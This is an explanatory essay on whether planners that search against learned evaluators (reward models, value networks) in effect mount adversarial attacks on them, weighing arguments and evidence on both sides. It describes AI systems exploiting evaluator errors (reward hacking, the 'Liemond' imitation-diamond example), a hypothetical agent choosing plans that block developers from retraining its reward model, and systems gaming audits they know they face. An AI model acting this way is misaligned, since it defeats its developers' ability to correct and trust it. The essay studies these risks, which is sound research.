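# Is a planner that searches against a learned value function an adversarial attacker?

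## Adversarial examples, learned evaluators and planners

An adversarial example is an input that someone found by searching for ways to make a trained machine-learning model err. In the best-known cases, a program changes a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to see, and an image classifier that had identified the picture correctly now gives a confident wrong answer.

A planner searches over actions or outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. In many AI systems, a trained model supplies the scores. Trained models overestimate some options, and a search for the highest score may settle on one of them. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have therefore compared planning with attacking. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) liken an optimizer that exploits the errors of a learned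 objective to a search for adversarial examples.

Comparing a planner to an adversarial attacker mixes two questions. The first is whether the scoring model has errors that a search could exploit, and the second is whether a planner's search will find and exploit them. They need separate answers because a model can have many errors that no planner ever reaches.

### What counts as an adversarial example

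Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, start from a broad definition: inputs "specifically designed to force a machine learning system to produce erroneous outputs". Most of the research works with something narrower. Take a normal input x, say a photograph, with its correct label y. Choose a way D of measuring the distance between two inputs, and a small number ε (epsilon). The attacker may replace x with any x′ closer to it than ε. If f is the model and L its loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, then the attacker's problem is:

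maximize L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε

Researchers often measure a model's robustness by averaging this worst-case loss over many normal inputs. For images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.01.

The limit on the size of the change keeps the label true. If the change is tiny, the picture still shows what it showed before, so a different answer must be wrong. The limit can be dropped in problems where something else guarantees the label. For example, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, a program that gets past a malware detector doesn't have to resemble a harmless program to succeed, as long as it is still malicious.

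In the broad sense, which drops the limit, the term also covers inputs with no normal starting point. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, show a mosaic of colour blocks, optimized against an image classifier, which the classifier labels a tabby cat with probability 0.99. The mosaic looks nothing like a cat and is far from the data manifold, the thin region of image space that contains real photographs. If a planner's output is ever an adversarial example, it is one in this broad sense, like the mosaic.

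Claims about attacks also need a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what it may change and what it knows. The attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes these goals as C(x′) ≠ y and C(x′) = t, where C is the classifier and t is the class the attacker has chosen. Sometimes only one direction of error matters. A malware detector's owner, for example, worries mainly about harmful programs that pass as harmless. The ε limit usually defines what the attacker may change. A white-box attacker has the model and its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send the model queries and read the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, following the old security principle that a design will not stay secret. Success rates mean little without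 a threat model, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in physical systems, warns against comparing them across threat models.

*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) stresses that the attacker in a threat model is hypothetical and may not exist. One reason to study such an attacker anyway is that random testing can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. A search directed at failures might find one quickly. This bears on planners because a planner's search can be good at reaching rare inputs even if nothing in the system is hostile.

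### Why tiny changes can be enough

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a linear model to explain why invisible changes can overturn a model's answer. A linear model simply multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

Suppose the model has 10,000 inputs and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Raising each input that has a positive weight by 0.01, and lowering each input that has a negative weight by 0.01, increases the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per input. Each increase is negligible, but together the 10,000 increases raise the score by 1.0.

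If a coin toss decides the direction of each move instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the total is typically about 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, as likely down as up. Each input has moved exactly as far as before, but the typical effect is a hundredth as large. If the score had to rise by 0.5 to change the model's answer, random noise would need a fluctuation fifty times its typical size, while the deliberate change, which raises the score by 1, would be more than enough.

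In general, for n inputs with weights of average size m, changing each input by ε times the sign of its weight raises the score by εmn, the most the limit allows. If the weights are equal in size, choosing the signs at random changes the score by about εm√n. Searching is therefore √n times as effective as guessing, or 100 times for 10,000 inputs and 1,000 times for a million.

A neural network has no single set of weights on its inputs, but anyone with access to it can compute the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each input. The fast gradient sign method treats the network as if it were linear around x and takes one step:

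x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. On handwritten digits they used an ε of 0.25, which still left the digits easy for people to read. This raised a linear classifier's error rate at telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A nonlinear network that classified all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

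The method works on deep networks, though perhaps not because of the linear explanation that motivated it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks behave along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The linear explanation predicts that both images lie in one region where the network is linear, but they lay in different regions, and the networks were more nonlinear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The arithmetic above is therefore exact for linear models and at best a rough picture for deep ones. It still establishes that small errors of no consequence under random noise can add up under a search.

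### Learned evaluators and world models

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores options. One common kind, the value function, comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error from numerical rewards. The return from a given moment is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a reward of 1.0 that arrives after 15 steps, which is worth 0.86 now if γ is 0.99. The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the system keeps following its current policy, the rule it uses to pick actions. In a board game scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of a position is the expected result from there. Nobody can tabulate these values except in small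 problems, so a neural network estimates them from experience.

Reward models do a similar job for language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual recipe. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A network then learns to give each answer a single number r, by minimizing this loss over many such pairs:

−log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) )

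The function σ turns any number into a probability, here the probability that a person prefers the first answer. Equal scores give 50%, and a 2-point lead gives about 88%. This loss depends only on the differences between the scores of answers that people have compared. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 system that made the recipe standard, used 33,000 prompts for this step. A reward model scores a whole answer, whereas a value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a point partway through.

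Robot planners often use a learned planning cost instead. In the systems that Tian and colleagues study, the goal is a picture. The system predicts the future that a plan would produce, and the plan's cost is the distance between that prediction and the goal picture, measured in the internal representation of a vision network. A low cost corresponds to a high score.

Each of these evaluators is a proxy for an option's true value, which is the return the policy would actually collect, the answer people would prefer, or the place the robot would end up. An exploit is an option that the evaluator mistakenly scores above one with a higher true value.

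A planner that searches over actions also needs a way to predict their results. In chess, the rules determine these. In other settings, the planner can use a world model, which is trained to predict the states that follow from a sequence of actions. A world model may predict full images or only a compact internal summary that omits detail the task does not need. A plan's score then depends on two trained models, because the evaluator scores the world model's prediction. An error in either model can cause an overestimate, and the search treats both cases the same because it uses only the final score.

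### Four ways to search

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to search against a learned evaluator. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The search can only pick from those n answers. An answer that the language model produces once in a million tries has about a 0.01% chance of appearing among 100 samples, however highly the reward model would score it.

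The cross-entropy method removes that restriction by changing the distribution it samples from. It draws a batch of action sequences from a bell-shaped probability distribution, scores them, fits a new distribution to the best few, and draws again. Because later rounds sample around the best earlier plans, the search can end up among plans that the first round would almost never have drawn. In the planner that Tian and colleagues tested, each plan has 25 actions, and each round samples 300 plans and keeps the best 30. After 30 rounds, the planner has scored 9,000 candidates and returns the centre of the final distribution.

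Monte Carlo tree search builds its plan move by move, as a branching tree of possible futures. At each state s already in the tree it follows the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · √( log N(s) / N(s, a) )

where Q is the average result of that action so far, N counts visits, and the constant c sets how strongly the search favours actions it has seldom tried. When it reaches a new state, a learned value function can estimate the outcome, and the search feeds that estimate back into the averages along the path. It repeats this many times and then plays the best action at the root. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, works this way. One output of its network suggests promising moves, which keeps the tree narrow, and another estimates the result of the game, which spares the search from playing every line to the end. MuZero, its successor, learns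 its own world model in place of the rules. An overestimated position attracts more visits, because its Q is high, but those visits also look at what comes after it, and that can bring the average back down.

Reinforcement learning shifts the work to training time. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. After many updates the model writes such answers straight away, without comparing candidates. Left alone, this process can carry the model far from where it began, so developers usually subtract a penalty:

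maximize (average reward score) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the current policy and π₀ is the starting one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under π to its probability under π₀, averaged over answers sampled from π. A larger β (beta) keeps the policy closer to π₀. Lambert notes that much research on the method concerns how best to use a given "KL budget".

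The KL penalty is the nearest thing in planning to the attacker's ε, but ε is a hard limit, whereas a large enough error in the reward model can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives a certain answer one time in a thousand, and training turns it into a model that always gives that answer. The KL divergence is then the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. With β at 0.05, the penalty subtracts about 0.35 points from the score, so training favors the change whenever the reward model rates the answer more than 0.35 above the starting model's average, even if that rating is wrong. The penalty also measures how unusual an answer is for the starting model, not how closely it resembles a good answer.

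### The two problems side by side

An attacker who wants a classifier to label a photograph x as class t searches for the image x′ near x with the highest score for t. A planner searches for the actions whose predicted outcome gets the highest score from a learned value function. Described this way, the two objectives are nearly identical, since each search tries to increase the output of a trained model.

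The attacker and the planner differ in whether a high score proves an error. The attacker starts from an input whose label is known and stays so close to it that the label cannot change, so a high score for any other class must be an error. A planner usually has no such starting point. It may change its plan as much as the available actions allow, and a plan may score very well because it is very good. Tian and colleagues find that the same kind of search can return a working plan or an adversarial one. To tell them apart, they run the plan in a simulator and call it adversarial if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but it fails to do so in the simulator.

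The linear argument also applies only partly here. It depends on how many numbers the search can adjust at once, and 25 actions contain far fewer numbers than a photograph does. But a planner that can make large changes depends less on making thousands of tiny ones.

| | Attack on a classifier (narrow sense) | Planner with a learned evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| What the search varies | One normal input, such as the pixels of a photograph | Whole action sequences or answers |
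| What the search maximizes | The classifier's loss on the correct label, or its score for a chosen wrong label | The evaluator's score, often for a future that a world model predicts |
| Which limits apply | The distance from the normal input must stay below ε | The available actions, the length of the plan and the computing budget, sometimes with a KL penalty; usually no small-change limit |
| Who knows the truth | The attacker, because the small change leaves the correct label as it was | Usually nobody during the search; execution or human judgement may show it later |
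| What happens to the winning input | The classifier mislabels it, and any harm depends on who relies on the label | The system carries out the plan or delivers the answer; in reinforcement learning, training also makes such answers more frequent |

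## The view that a planner attacks its own evaluator

Many alignment researchers think that a planner with a learned evaluator in effect attacks that evaluator, even if the planner has no hostile intent. They reason that if the evaluator overrates some bad plans, a search for the highest score will tend to end at one of them, much as an attacker's search would. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, compared optimizers to adversarial attacks. On this view, an evaluator that scores ordinary plans accurately may still be unfit for a planner to search against.

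### The argument in four premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. The evaluator overrates some bad plans.
2. The planner picks the plan with the highest score.
3. The plans it searches through include some of these overrated ones.
4. At least one of those scores higher than every good plan in the search.

If all of this is true, the planner picks a bad plan. The logic is simple, so the dispute is about the premises.

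A little algebra shows how large the overrating has to be. Let V(p) be the true value of a plan p and e(p) the evaluator's error, so that the score is V(p) + e(p). A bad plan b outscores a good plan g when

e(b) − e(g) > V(g) − V(b)

Suppose the best plan is worth 10 and the evaluator scores it correctly, while a bad plan is worth −5. The planner will choose the bad plan only if the evaluator overrates it by more than 15 points. Now suppose the planner compares a million plans, and the evaluator overrates the bad plan by 20 points but scores all the others correctly. The evaluator's average error is only 0.00002 points, so it would do very well on any ordinary accuracy test. The planner still returns the bad plan, because its score of 15 is higher than 10.

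The argument requires large errors that the planner can find, since real planners don't compare every possible plan. Random sampling will almost never find an overrated plan if such plans are rare enough. The cross-entropy method does better when similar plans also score well, because each round then moves closer to the overrated one. If only one plan is overrated and similar plans are scored correctly, their scores don't guide the search toward it.

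A planner can attack its evaluator without malice. *Robustness*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, gives a well-known example with people in the planner's place. Officials in Hanoi paid for rat tails to reduce the number of rats. People cut off the tails to collect the money, and the rat population grew. This could happen without anyone wanting more rats. The bounty was a fixed rule, not a trained model, but a learned evaluator that leaves out something people care about has the same kind of gap.

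True value can even fall to zero when the planner isn't optimizing for or against it. Suppose a factory can make either one diamond or a hundred imitations a day, and an evaluator that can't distinguish them gives one point per stone. A planner that maximizes this score will make only imitations, which earn 100 points a day instead of 1. It gains nothing from the absence of diamonds, but the imitations take up all the machine time, so the factory makes no diamonds, just as it would if the planner were trying to prevent their production.

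### A tree-search agent

Suppose an agent in the same factory plans by Monte Carlo tree search, as MuZero does, using a value network, a world model and an action network that suggests promising actions. Its developers trained it to make diamonds, and no imitations of this kind appeared in training, so the value network was never trained to distinguish them from real diamonds.

At the root of the tree, the action network suggests either improving the process for making diamonds or retooling to make a cheaper stone. Both look like manufacturing decisions that worked well in training. The world model correctly predicts that the first will produce a modest stock of diamonds and the second a large stock of imitations. The value network scores the first state 0.6 and the second 0.9, although the second is worth nothing by the standard the network was trained to predict.

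If the constant c in the search rule is 1 and the two averages don't change, the search makes about 950 of its first 1,000 visits to the imitations, and the agent then retools the factory.

Looking further ahead sometimes corrects the mistake, because tree search is good at removing errors that show up a few moves later. If a buyer tests the stones two steps later, and the value network gives a low score to a warehouse full of returned goods, that score lowers the average for the imitations and they lose their lead. But if the value network still scores the imitations as diamonds at every depth the search reaches, tree search has no way to remove the error, and extra visits only reinforce it.

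This agent's world model predicts accurately and its action network proposes sensible actions, but together with the tree search they find an input that the value network scores abnormally high. People who hold this view therefore call the planner an adversary, even though no single part of the agent searches for flaws in the value network. Improving the other parts doesn't clearly help, because a better world model lets the search find more overrated plans as well as more good ones.

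Training can make matters worse if developers train the action network to suggest whatever the value network rates highly. When the agent comes across an overrated action during that training, the action network will suggest similar actions more often. The action network thereby picks up information about the value network's errors, even though no part of the agent has inspected the value network's weights.

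The example also doesn't depend on the agent deceiving itself. Suppose the agent considers rewriting its value network so that everything scores highly afterwards. The present network evaluates that plan and gives it a low score, because the predicted future contains no diamonds. The imitation plan gets a high score because the present network scores imitations as diamonds.

Critics answer that a capable agent would plan to get diamonds, not to raise the value network's output, and so would have little reason to think of imitation diamonds. That reply may hold for other designs, but this agent chooses actions by their scores. The argument doesn't apply to a model trained only to imitate human behaviour, because such a model doesn't choose by score. It starts to apply when developers add a reward model to select among the model's answers or to train it further.

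### Reasons to expect large errors

The factory example assumes that the evaluator has a serious error. In *All of DaemonicSigil's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum comments, the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil makes a general claim that supports this assumption. DaemonicSigil is highly confident that if a neural network learns to imitate a value function with a high-dimensional input (one made up of very many numbers), a search will be able to find many inputs that the network overrates.

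One reason to believe this view is that the training data fix the network's output on only a tiny part of the input space. Many different functions fit those data equally well, and elsewhere the output depends on how the network happens to generalize. With so many other inputs, it would take luck, or very good generalization, for none of them to score above the best genuine one. Training favours some functions over others, which surely prevents many errors, but it is not guaranteed to prevent all the large ones.

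Experiments with images provide some support for this view. When a program searches freely for the picture that an image classifier rates most dog-like, the result is usually a strange texture with hints of dog in it, not a photograph of a dog. DaemonicSigil predicts a similar result for networks that detect faces but has not tested it. The mosaic that a classifier labeled a tabby cat is another example. However, a planner has less freedom than a program that edits images, and it may be unable to produce the equivalent of an arbitrary mosaic in the world it acts in.

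*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, collects the broadest range of evidence. It argues that anyone with moderate resources can probably exploit any current machine-learning system that does a non-trivial task. Its examples include language models, robot controllers and a Go program stronger than any human player. FAR.AI knew of no such system that had withstood a well-resourced attack.

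Image classifiers have received the most attention, and the essay reports real but limited progress on them. DensePure, one of the best defences at the time, could guarantee a correct answer on 77.8% of test images against any change within a small limit. The figure was 54.6% when the limit was three times as large, though people still could not see the changes. The best undefended classifier got 91.0% of unaltered images right. Defences also tend to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a developer who wants the most capable evaluator has a reason to leave them out.

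These results are good evidence that trained models have exploitable errors. They are weaker evidence about planners, because in most of these cases people designed the attack to find errors.

### Models that help to train other models

In many proposals for aligning AI, one model, such as a reward model, helps developers train or check another. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls the first model the helper and the second the main system, and argues that such proposals will fail if the main system exploits the helper. The helper's errors are more worrying than the main system's own, because a main system that learns by exploiting them may end up with the wrong aims. If its aims were good, it might be able to repair exploitable errors of its own.

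FAR.AI estimates the danger in each proposal from the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. The ability grows with the main system's computing resources and its knowledge of the helper, which may range from a rough idea of the method to a full copy of the weights. The incentive depends mostly on whether training rewards the main system for getting a high score from the helper. FAR.AI based these ratings on judgement, not measurement.

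| Proposal | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people to judge work they could not judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning, in which a model copies human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification, in which copies of an imitation-trained model answer each other's sub-questions and a new model learns from the result | High | Low | Medium |
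| Auditing tools, which test or inspect a finished model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings depend more on incentive than on ability. Medium ability with high incentive is rated high risk, while high ability with low incentive is rated only medium. This fits the four-premise argument, in which an evaluator's errors do no damage until something selects for them.

Reinforcement learning on a reward model selects for high-scoring answers by design. People can keep checking answers and correcting the reward model during training, but the system being trained may find new exploits faster than they can fix the old ones, or it may learn to produce answers that fool the people too. Scalable oversight is meant to address the second problem by having models help people check answers, but it doesn't protect against answers that fool both.

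Imitation learning puts much less pressure on the helper, because training rewards the model for matching demonstrations rather than for getting a high score. Its closest equivalent to an exploit is overfitting, where the model memorizes peculiarities of the demonstrations. But imitation brings a model only to about human level.

Distillation and amplification attempts to go further by having a model that has learned by imitation break a hard question into smaller ones and put them to copies of itself. The model has an incentive to avoid questions its copies are likely to get wrong, so the procedure steers away from their errors. But the copies share the same weaknesses, and one bad answer deep in the tree of questions could make the answers above it wrong.

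Auditing tools are the least exposed to optimization pressure, provided that developers don't train on the results. In practice, developers still apply some pressure indirectly. If a team stops a training run whenever a tool raises an alarm, changes the settings and starts again, it is selecting for models that don't raise the alarm. Researchers overfit to test sets in the same way.

The word "incentive" has two meanings in this table. For a system trained on a reward model, it means that training strengthens whatever scores well, which would be true even of a very simple optimizer with no aims of its own. For an auditing tool, the worry is partly that the main system has long-term goals, understands that people are testing it and sees an advantage in passing. Only the first, incidental discovery, follows from the four premises. The second is a targeted attack, and claiming it requires separate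 evidence that the system has such goals.

FAR.AI roughly estimated whether and when researchers will solve the problem of exploitable helpers. It gave a 20% chance that they solve it before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on an enormous scale, a 45% chance that they solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that nobody ever does. The problem counts as solved if nobody can in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller failures remain, such as a system that attackers can always trick into paying 10% too much in a trade.

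FAR.AI also acknowledged that greater capability often improves robustness, and that today's vulnerabilities may just mean that today's models understand less than they seem to. But it cited the Go results, in which a program far above human level still lost to an attack. FAR.AI preferred work on methods that tolerate faulty helpers to further work on making helpers robust, because a great deal of research on robustness had already produced only modest gains.

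### A perfect judge who is too slow

The argument doesn't depend on bad training data either. Suppose a panel of judges always evaluates outcomes correctly but takes weeks over each one. Developers can't run millions of training steps at that speed, so they train a reward model on the panel's verdicts and let the agent optimize the reward model's score. The agent has no hidden goals. The only flaw is that the reward model mis-scores some outcomes unlike those the panel has seen.

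Retraining the reward model can work well against this problem if the agent learns by trial and error and its mistakes do little harm. Whenever the agent finds an overrated outcome, the panel judges it and the developers retrain the model, which removes that exploit. But an agent with a good world model can make a plan it has never tried, and the panel sees the outcome only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

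Such an agent's world model might also predict that developers will retrain the reward model, and that the outcomes the agent now rates highly will then become rarer. A plan that prevents the retraining may therefore get a higher score from the current reward model. Again, this requires no extra motive, but the agent must be able to predict and influence its developers' behaviour.

How bad this would be depends on which outcomes the reward model scores highest. They could be close to what the panel would choose, in which case the agent would do somewhat worse than it might have, but nobody would be harmed.

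Developers can also put a second check between the search and the action. The check could reject plans whose outcomes look unlike anything in the training data. This probably helps, because recognizing that an outcome is strange is easier than scoring it correctly. But the search will then select for plans that the check misses, and the check can also reject good plans because they are new. DaemonicSigil suggests a check aimed at manipulation. The agent evaluates each plan twice, the second time with random noise in place of the world model's predictions of what people will do. A plan that does well only in the first evaluation probably depends on steering particular people, so the agent discards it. The agent would probably also discard plans that depend on people's ordinary cooperation.

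### What would refute the premises

The claim that an evaluator overrates some bad plans is empirical, and for a small enough problem one could test it by checking every plan. For large networks, the best refutation would be a proof that limits the evaluator's error on every plan the planner can consider. Current guarantees fall far short of this because they cover only small neighbourhoods of ordinary images. A clean record on random tests is weak evidence against the claim, for the reason Carlini and colleagues gave about rare failures. The evidence would be much stronger if skilled attackers with full access to the evaluator searched for overrated plans and found none.

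Whether the planner selects by score depends on the system. Best-of-n sampling and the tree-search agent do so by construction. It is an open empirical question for networks trained by reinforcement learning that have no explicit search. Experimenters could put such a network in situations where it could take an overrated action that it understands. If it regularly chose a better action with a lower score instead, it would not be selecting by score, whatever its training had rewarded.

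To test whether the planner's search space contains overrated plans, one can give an attacker the same actions, plan length and world model as the planner. If the attacker finds none, the evaluator's errors on other plans don't matter for this planner. If it finds one, the planner might still miss it, so the next step is to run the planner many times and count how often it returns an overrated plan.

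The claim that bad plans outscore good ones is the easiest to measure and the one most likely to vary between systems. Developers can carry out the planner's choice, in a simulator if necessary, and compare the result with the best plan they know of. If the evaluator is never wrong by more than δ (delta) points in either direction, the highest-scoring plan's true value is at most 2δ below that of the best plan in the search, because the evaluator can overrate that plan by at most δ and underrate the best one by at most δ. With a δ of 0.5, a planner might choose a plan one point worse than the best, but it would never prefer a plan worth −5 to one worth 10. Developers could therefore show that a planner is safe from disastrous exploits by showing that the evaluator's worst error, not just its average error, is small compared with the difference between an acceptable plan and a disastrous one.

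## The view that the comparison misleads

Most people who reject the comparison accept that learned evaluators have errors a determined attacker could exploit, but they doubt that a planner will find and exploit them. Some argue that an agent uses its planner to pursue its goals, and that nothing in that process leads it to its evaluator's errors. Others make the statistical argument that an evaluator only has to correctly rank the options its planner encounters.

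### What an agent asks its planner for

The tree-search agent in the factory example searched for whatever its value network scored highest. Sceptics have in mind a different agent, which uses its planner as a general tool for finding ways to reach a given goal. The agent might ask for a route across town or a better way to make diamonds. It could also ask for the plan that would maximize its evaluator's output, but it has no particular reason to. When the planner returns a plan, the agent can reject it for being too extreme or for conflicting with something else it wants.

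On this view, the evaluator matters mainly during training, when it strengthens the habits of thought that lead to good results. An agent shaped by high scores need not aim for them. Pope (2023) draws an analogy to human vision in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Learning has tuned the visual system to predict what it will see next, yet people don't sit in dark rooms to make prediction easy. Pope later added that this overclaims a bit, because the brain may reward some kinds of predictability. He makes the same point about language models, which learn by predicting text but don't simply choose the most predictable text when a prompt tells them they can influence their future training data.

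These cases are good evidence that training on a score doesn't always produce a system that pursues that score, but they provide little evidence about agents that select plans by score, such as the tree-search agent.

### Diamonds and Liemonds

The imitation diamonds in the factory example come from a long exchange between DaemonicSigil, who calls them "Liemonds", and a sceptic. Both assume an agent that has learned to value diamonds and judges ordinary cases correctly, but would mistake a Liemond for a diamond if it saw one. Liemonds are much cheaper than diamonds to make in bulk. They disagree about whether the agent would ever set out to make Liemonds.

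The sceptic thinks the agent wouldn't pursue Liemonds. Training rewarded the agent for getting diamonds, so it strengthened thoughts that lead to diamonds, such as studying geology. Liemonds come from a different process, and nobody makes them by accident while trying to make diamonds. If the agent wants to know more, it will look up the word "diamond", or ask about the hard, clear stones in engagement rings, and most of what it learns will be about real diamonds. It would have to ask a different question to find out how to make Liemonds. Each success also makes the agent better at finding real diamonds, so plans for getting them make up a growing share of those it considers.

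DaemonicSigil replies that this agent isn't very bright. An intelligent agent compares several plans and can think of things it never met in training. Someone who cares about saving lives, and learned to do so only from ordinary living humans, may still decide to help people freeze their heads in the hope that a computer will one day run their minds. Similarly, an agent that can think of opening a printing shop to earn money can think of printing the money. Once the agent considers the Liemond plan, it rates it far above the others. It doesn't regard this as cheating, because by its own standard it has found an excellent way to make diamonds.

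The sceptic's point about looking things up is strong when the agent asks how diamonds form or where to buy them. It is weaker when the agent wants to cut costs, because anyone looking for the cheapest clear, hard, brilliant stones will soon read about cubic zirconia.

DaemonicSigil's main worry is deployment. Suppose only one type of Liemond was possible in training, and the developers corrected the evaluator when the agent made some. After deployment, a second type becomes possible. The evaluator has not been trained on it, and the agent has not learned to avoid it. The sceptic replies that every learned system has to cope with changes in its surroundings. The agent could now exploit new errors in the evaluator, but most of the other things it could do have nothing to do with those errors. In the sceptic's view, DaemonicSigil has shown that the agent could exploit its evaluator and then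 assumed that it will.

An agent that relies on what worked before also needs a way to tell what worked. If it counts a crate of Liemonds as a success, it will repeat whatever produced the crate. Planning from experience therefore still needs a sound evaluator, but this requirement is much easier to meet. The evaluator has to be right only about the results that training produced, which people can inspect, rather than about every plan the agent might imagine.

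### What training leaves behind

Correcting the evaluator may not remove the agent's habit of looking for tricks. DaemonicSigil imagines an agent that finds a new exploit about every 100 training steps, and developers who take about 50 steps to correct the evaluator. During those 50 steps, training strengthens whatever habit led the agent to the exploit. The correction stops this strengthening but doesn't weaken the habit, because it changes only the evaluator. About 50 steps later the agent finds another exploit, and training strengthens the habit again. The sceptic answers that training doesn't strengthen a habit of trying odd tricks on balance, while it steadily strengthens habits that produce diamonds, and these crowd out the habit of trying tricks.

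These numbers are illustrative, and the outcome depends on how the developers train the agent. The developers could use each correction to also train the action network to propose such plans less often. DaemonicSigil suggests this but expects it to make the agent explore less, and doubts that the training would generalize to new kinds of exploit.

A similar dispute arises over agents whose action network learns from the evaluator's scores but doesn't consult the evaluator when it acts. Suppose the evaluator slightly overrates blue diamonds. DaemonicSigil expects the action network to pick up a preference for blue, so an agent that finds a bucket of blue paint might start painting diamonds. The sceptic replies that the network learned only from states it reached in training, which didn't include painted diamonds. This reply works better against a huge error that the agent never encountered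 in training than against a small one it encountered often, since an agent that has collected thousands of overrated blue diamonds has had many chances to learn to prefer blue.

The two agree about some designs. The sceptic accepts that the evaluator must withstand attack if an agent weighs every possible future by its score, but thinks such planning is too wasteful for any capable agent. DaemonicSigil worries much less about an agent that learns directly from real rewards, without a learned evaluator, but doubts that this method learns efficiently enough to produce a very capable agent.

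### Turner's position

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, accepts that an agent that aims only for a high output from a grader (an evaluator of plans) will search for the grader's mistakes. He concludes that nobody should build such an agent. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". He would rather train an agent to care about diamonds than about anyone's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will yield. He compares a schoolchild who wants to work hard with one who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work. Only the second benefits from learning what sways her judgement.

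The second child can still choose badly. A correspondent suggested to Turner that the boy might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner agreed, but pointed out that the boy wasn't looking for a plan that would fool him. He would come across the bad plan by accident, and avoiding targeted attacks doesn't prevent that.

Turner's rough program for a diamond-seeking agent also selects by score. It samples five changes to the current plan, keeps the first one that increases the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats until it can't find an improvement. Turner expects a reflective agent, one that can think about its own thinking, to avoid lines of thought that would mislead it. That might well stop the agent from imagining a manipulative superintelligence in detail, but it wouldn't obviously stop it from making Liemonds, because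 the agent sees nothing wrong with them.

### Ten thousand faces

The source of the candidate plans may matter more than the evaluator's worst errors. The sceptic's example is a face classifier that is easy to fool. Searching all possible images for the highest score may well turn up something that isn't a face. But if a program draws 10,000 images from a generator trained on photographs of faces and keeps the five that the classifier scores highest, the sceptic expects all five to be faces. The generator turns almost any random input into a natural-looking face, so the candidates will hardly ever include images that fool the classifier.

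An agent could plan in the same way, by drafting a few plans with a model of what has worked before and picking the best. It needs to compare fewer plans when the drafts are better.

DaemonicSigil largely accepts this, and measures the selection in bits, where each bit doubles the number of candidates. Choosing one image from 10,000 takes a little over 13 bits. If it takes 30 bits to get an image from the generator that fools the classifier, then choosing from 10,000 is safe. Nobody in the exchange knew the real figure, which could be large enough to make the problem disappear in practice. But DaemonicSigil expects this protection to fail if developers train the generator to produce images that the classifier scores highly, because the generator would learn to fool the classifier.

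Generated faces had already come up in a wider dispute about whether small errors in a learned goal ruin the result. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, pointed out that they look right although nobody could write down everything that makes a face look right. Her opponents answered that the programs weren't producing the *most* face-like image possible, which they expected to look nothing like a human. Others replied that nobody makes pictures by searching for the most face-like image unless they want something horrifying.

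That reply is convincing for pictures, because people who want a face are happy with an ordinary one. But developers often want plans better than any they have seen, which gives them a reason to compare more candidates or to train the generator on the score. Some planners use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a finished output in many small steps. Giving the evaluator more influence in these planners reportedly produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

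### Accuracy on the plans a planner meets

Adversarial examples fool image classifiers, but Carlsmith (2025) notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that classifiers are often reliable enough for real use, including on pictures unlike their training data. A program can recognize cats without agreeing with people about every possible image. Carlsmith thinks an AI system's motives may similarly be strange and still lead it to refuse harmful actions in the situations it actually meets.

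Some simple mathematics shows when accuracy on ordinary plans is enough. Suppose an evaluator has a certain average error, ignoring sign, on plans drawn from some source. A planner then selects among plans from that source, which makes some of them more likely than they were. If it makes no plan more than K times as likely, then

average error on the chosen plans ≤ K × average error on the source's plans

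For best-of-n sampling, K is at most n, because a plan can't win unless it is one of the n draws.

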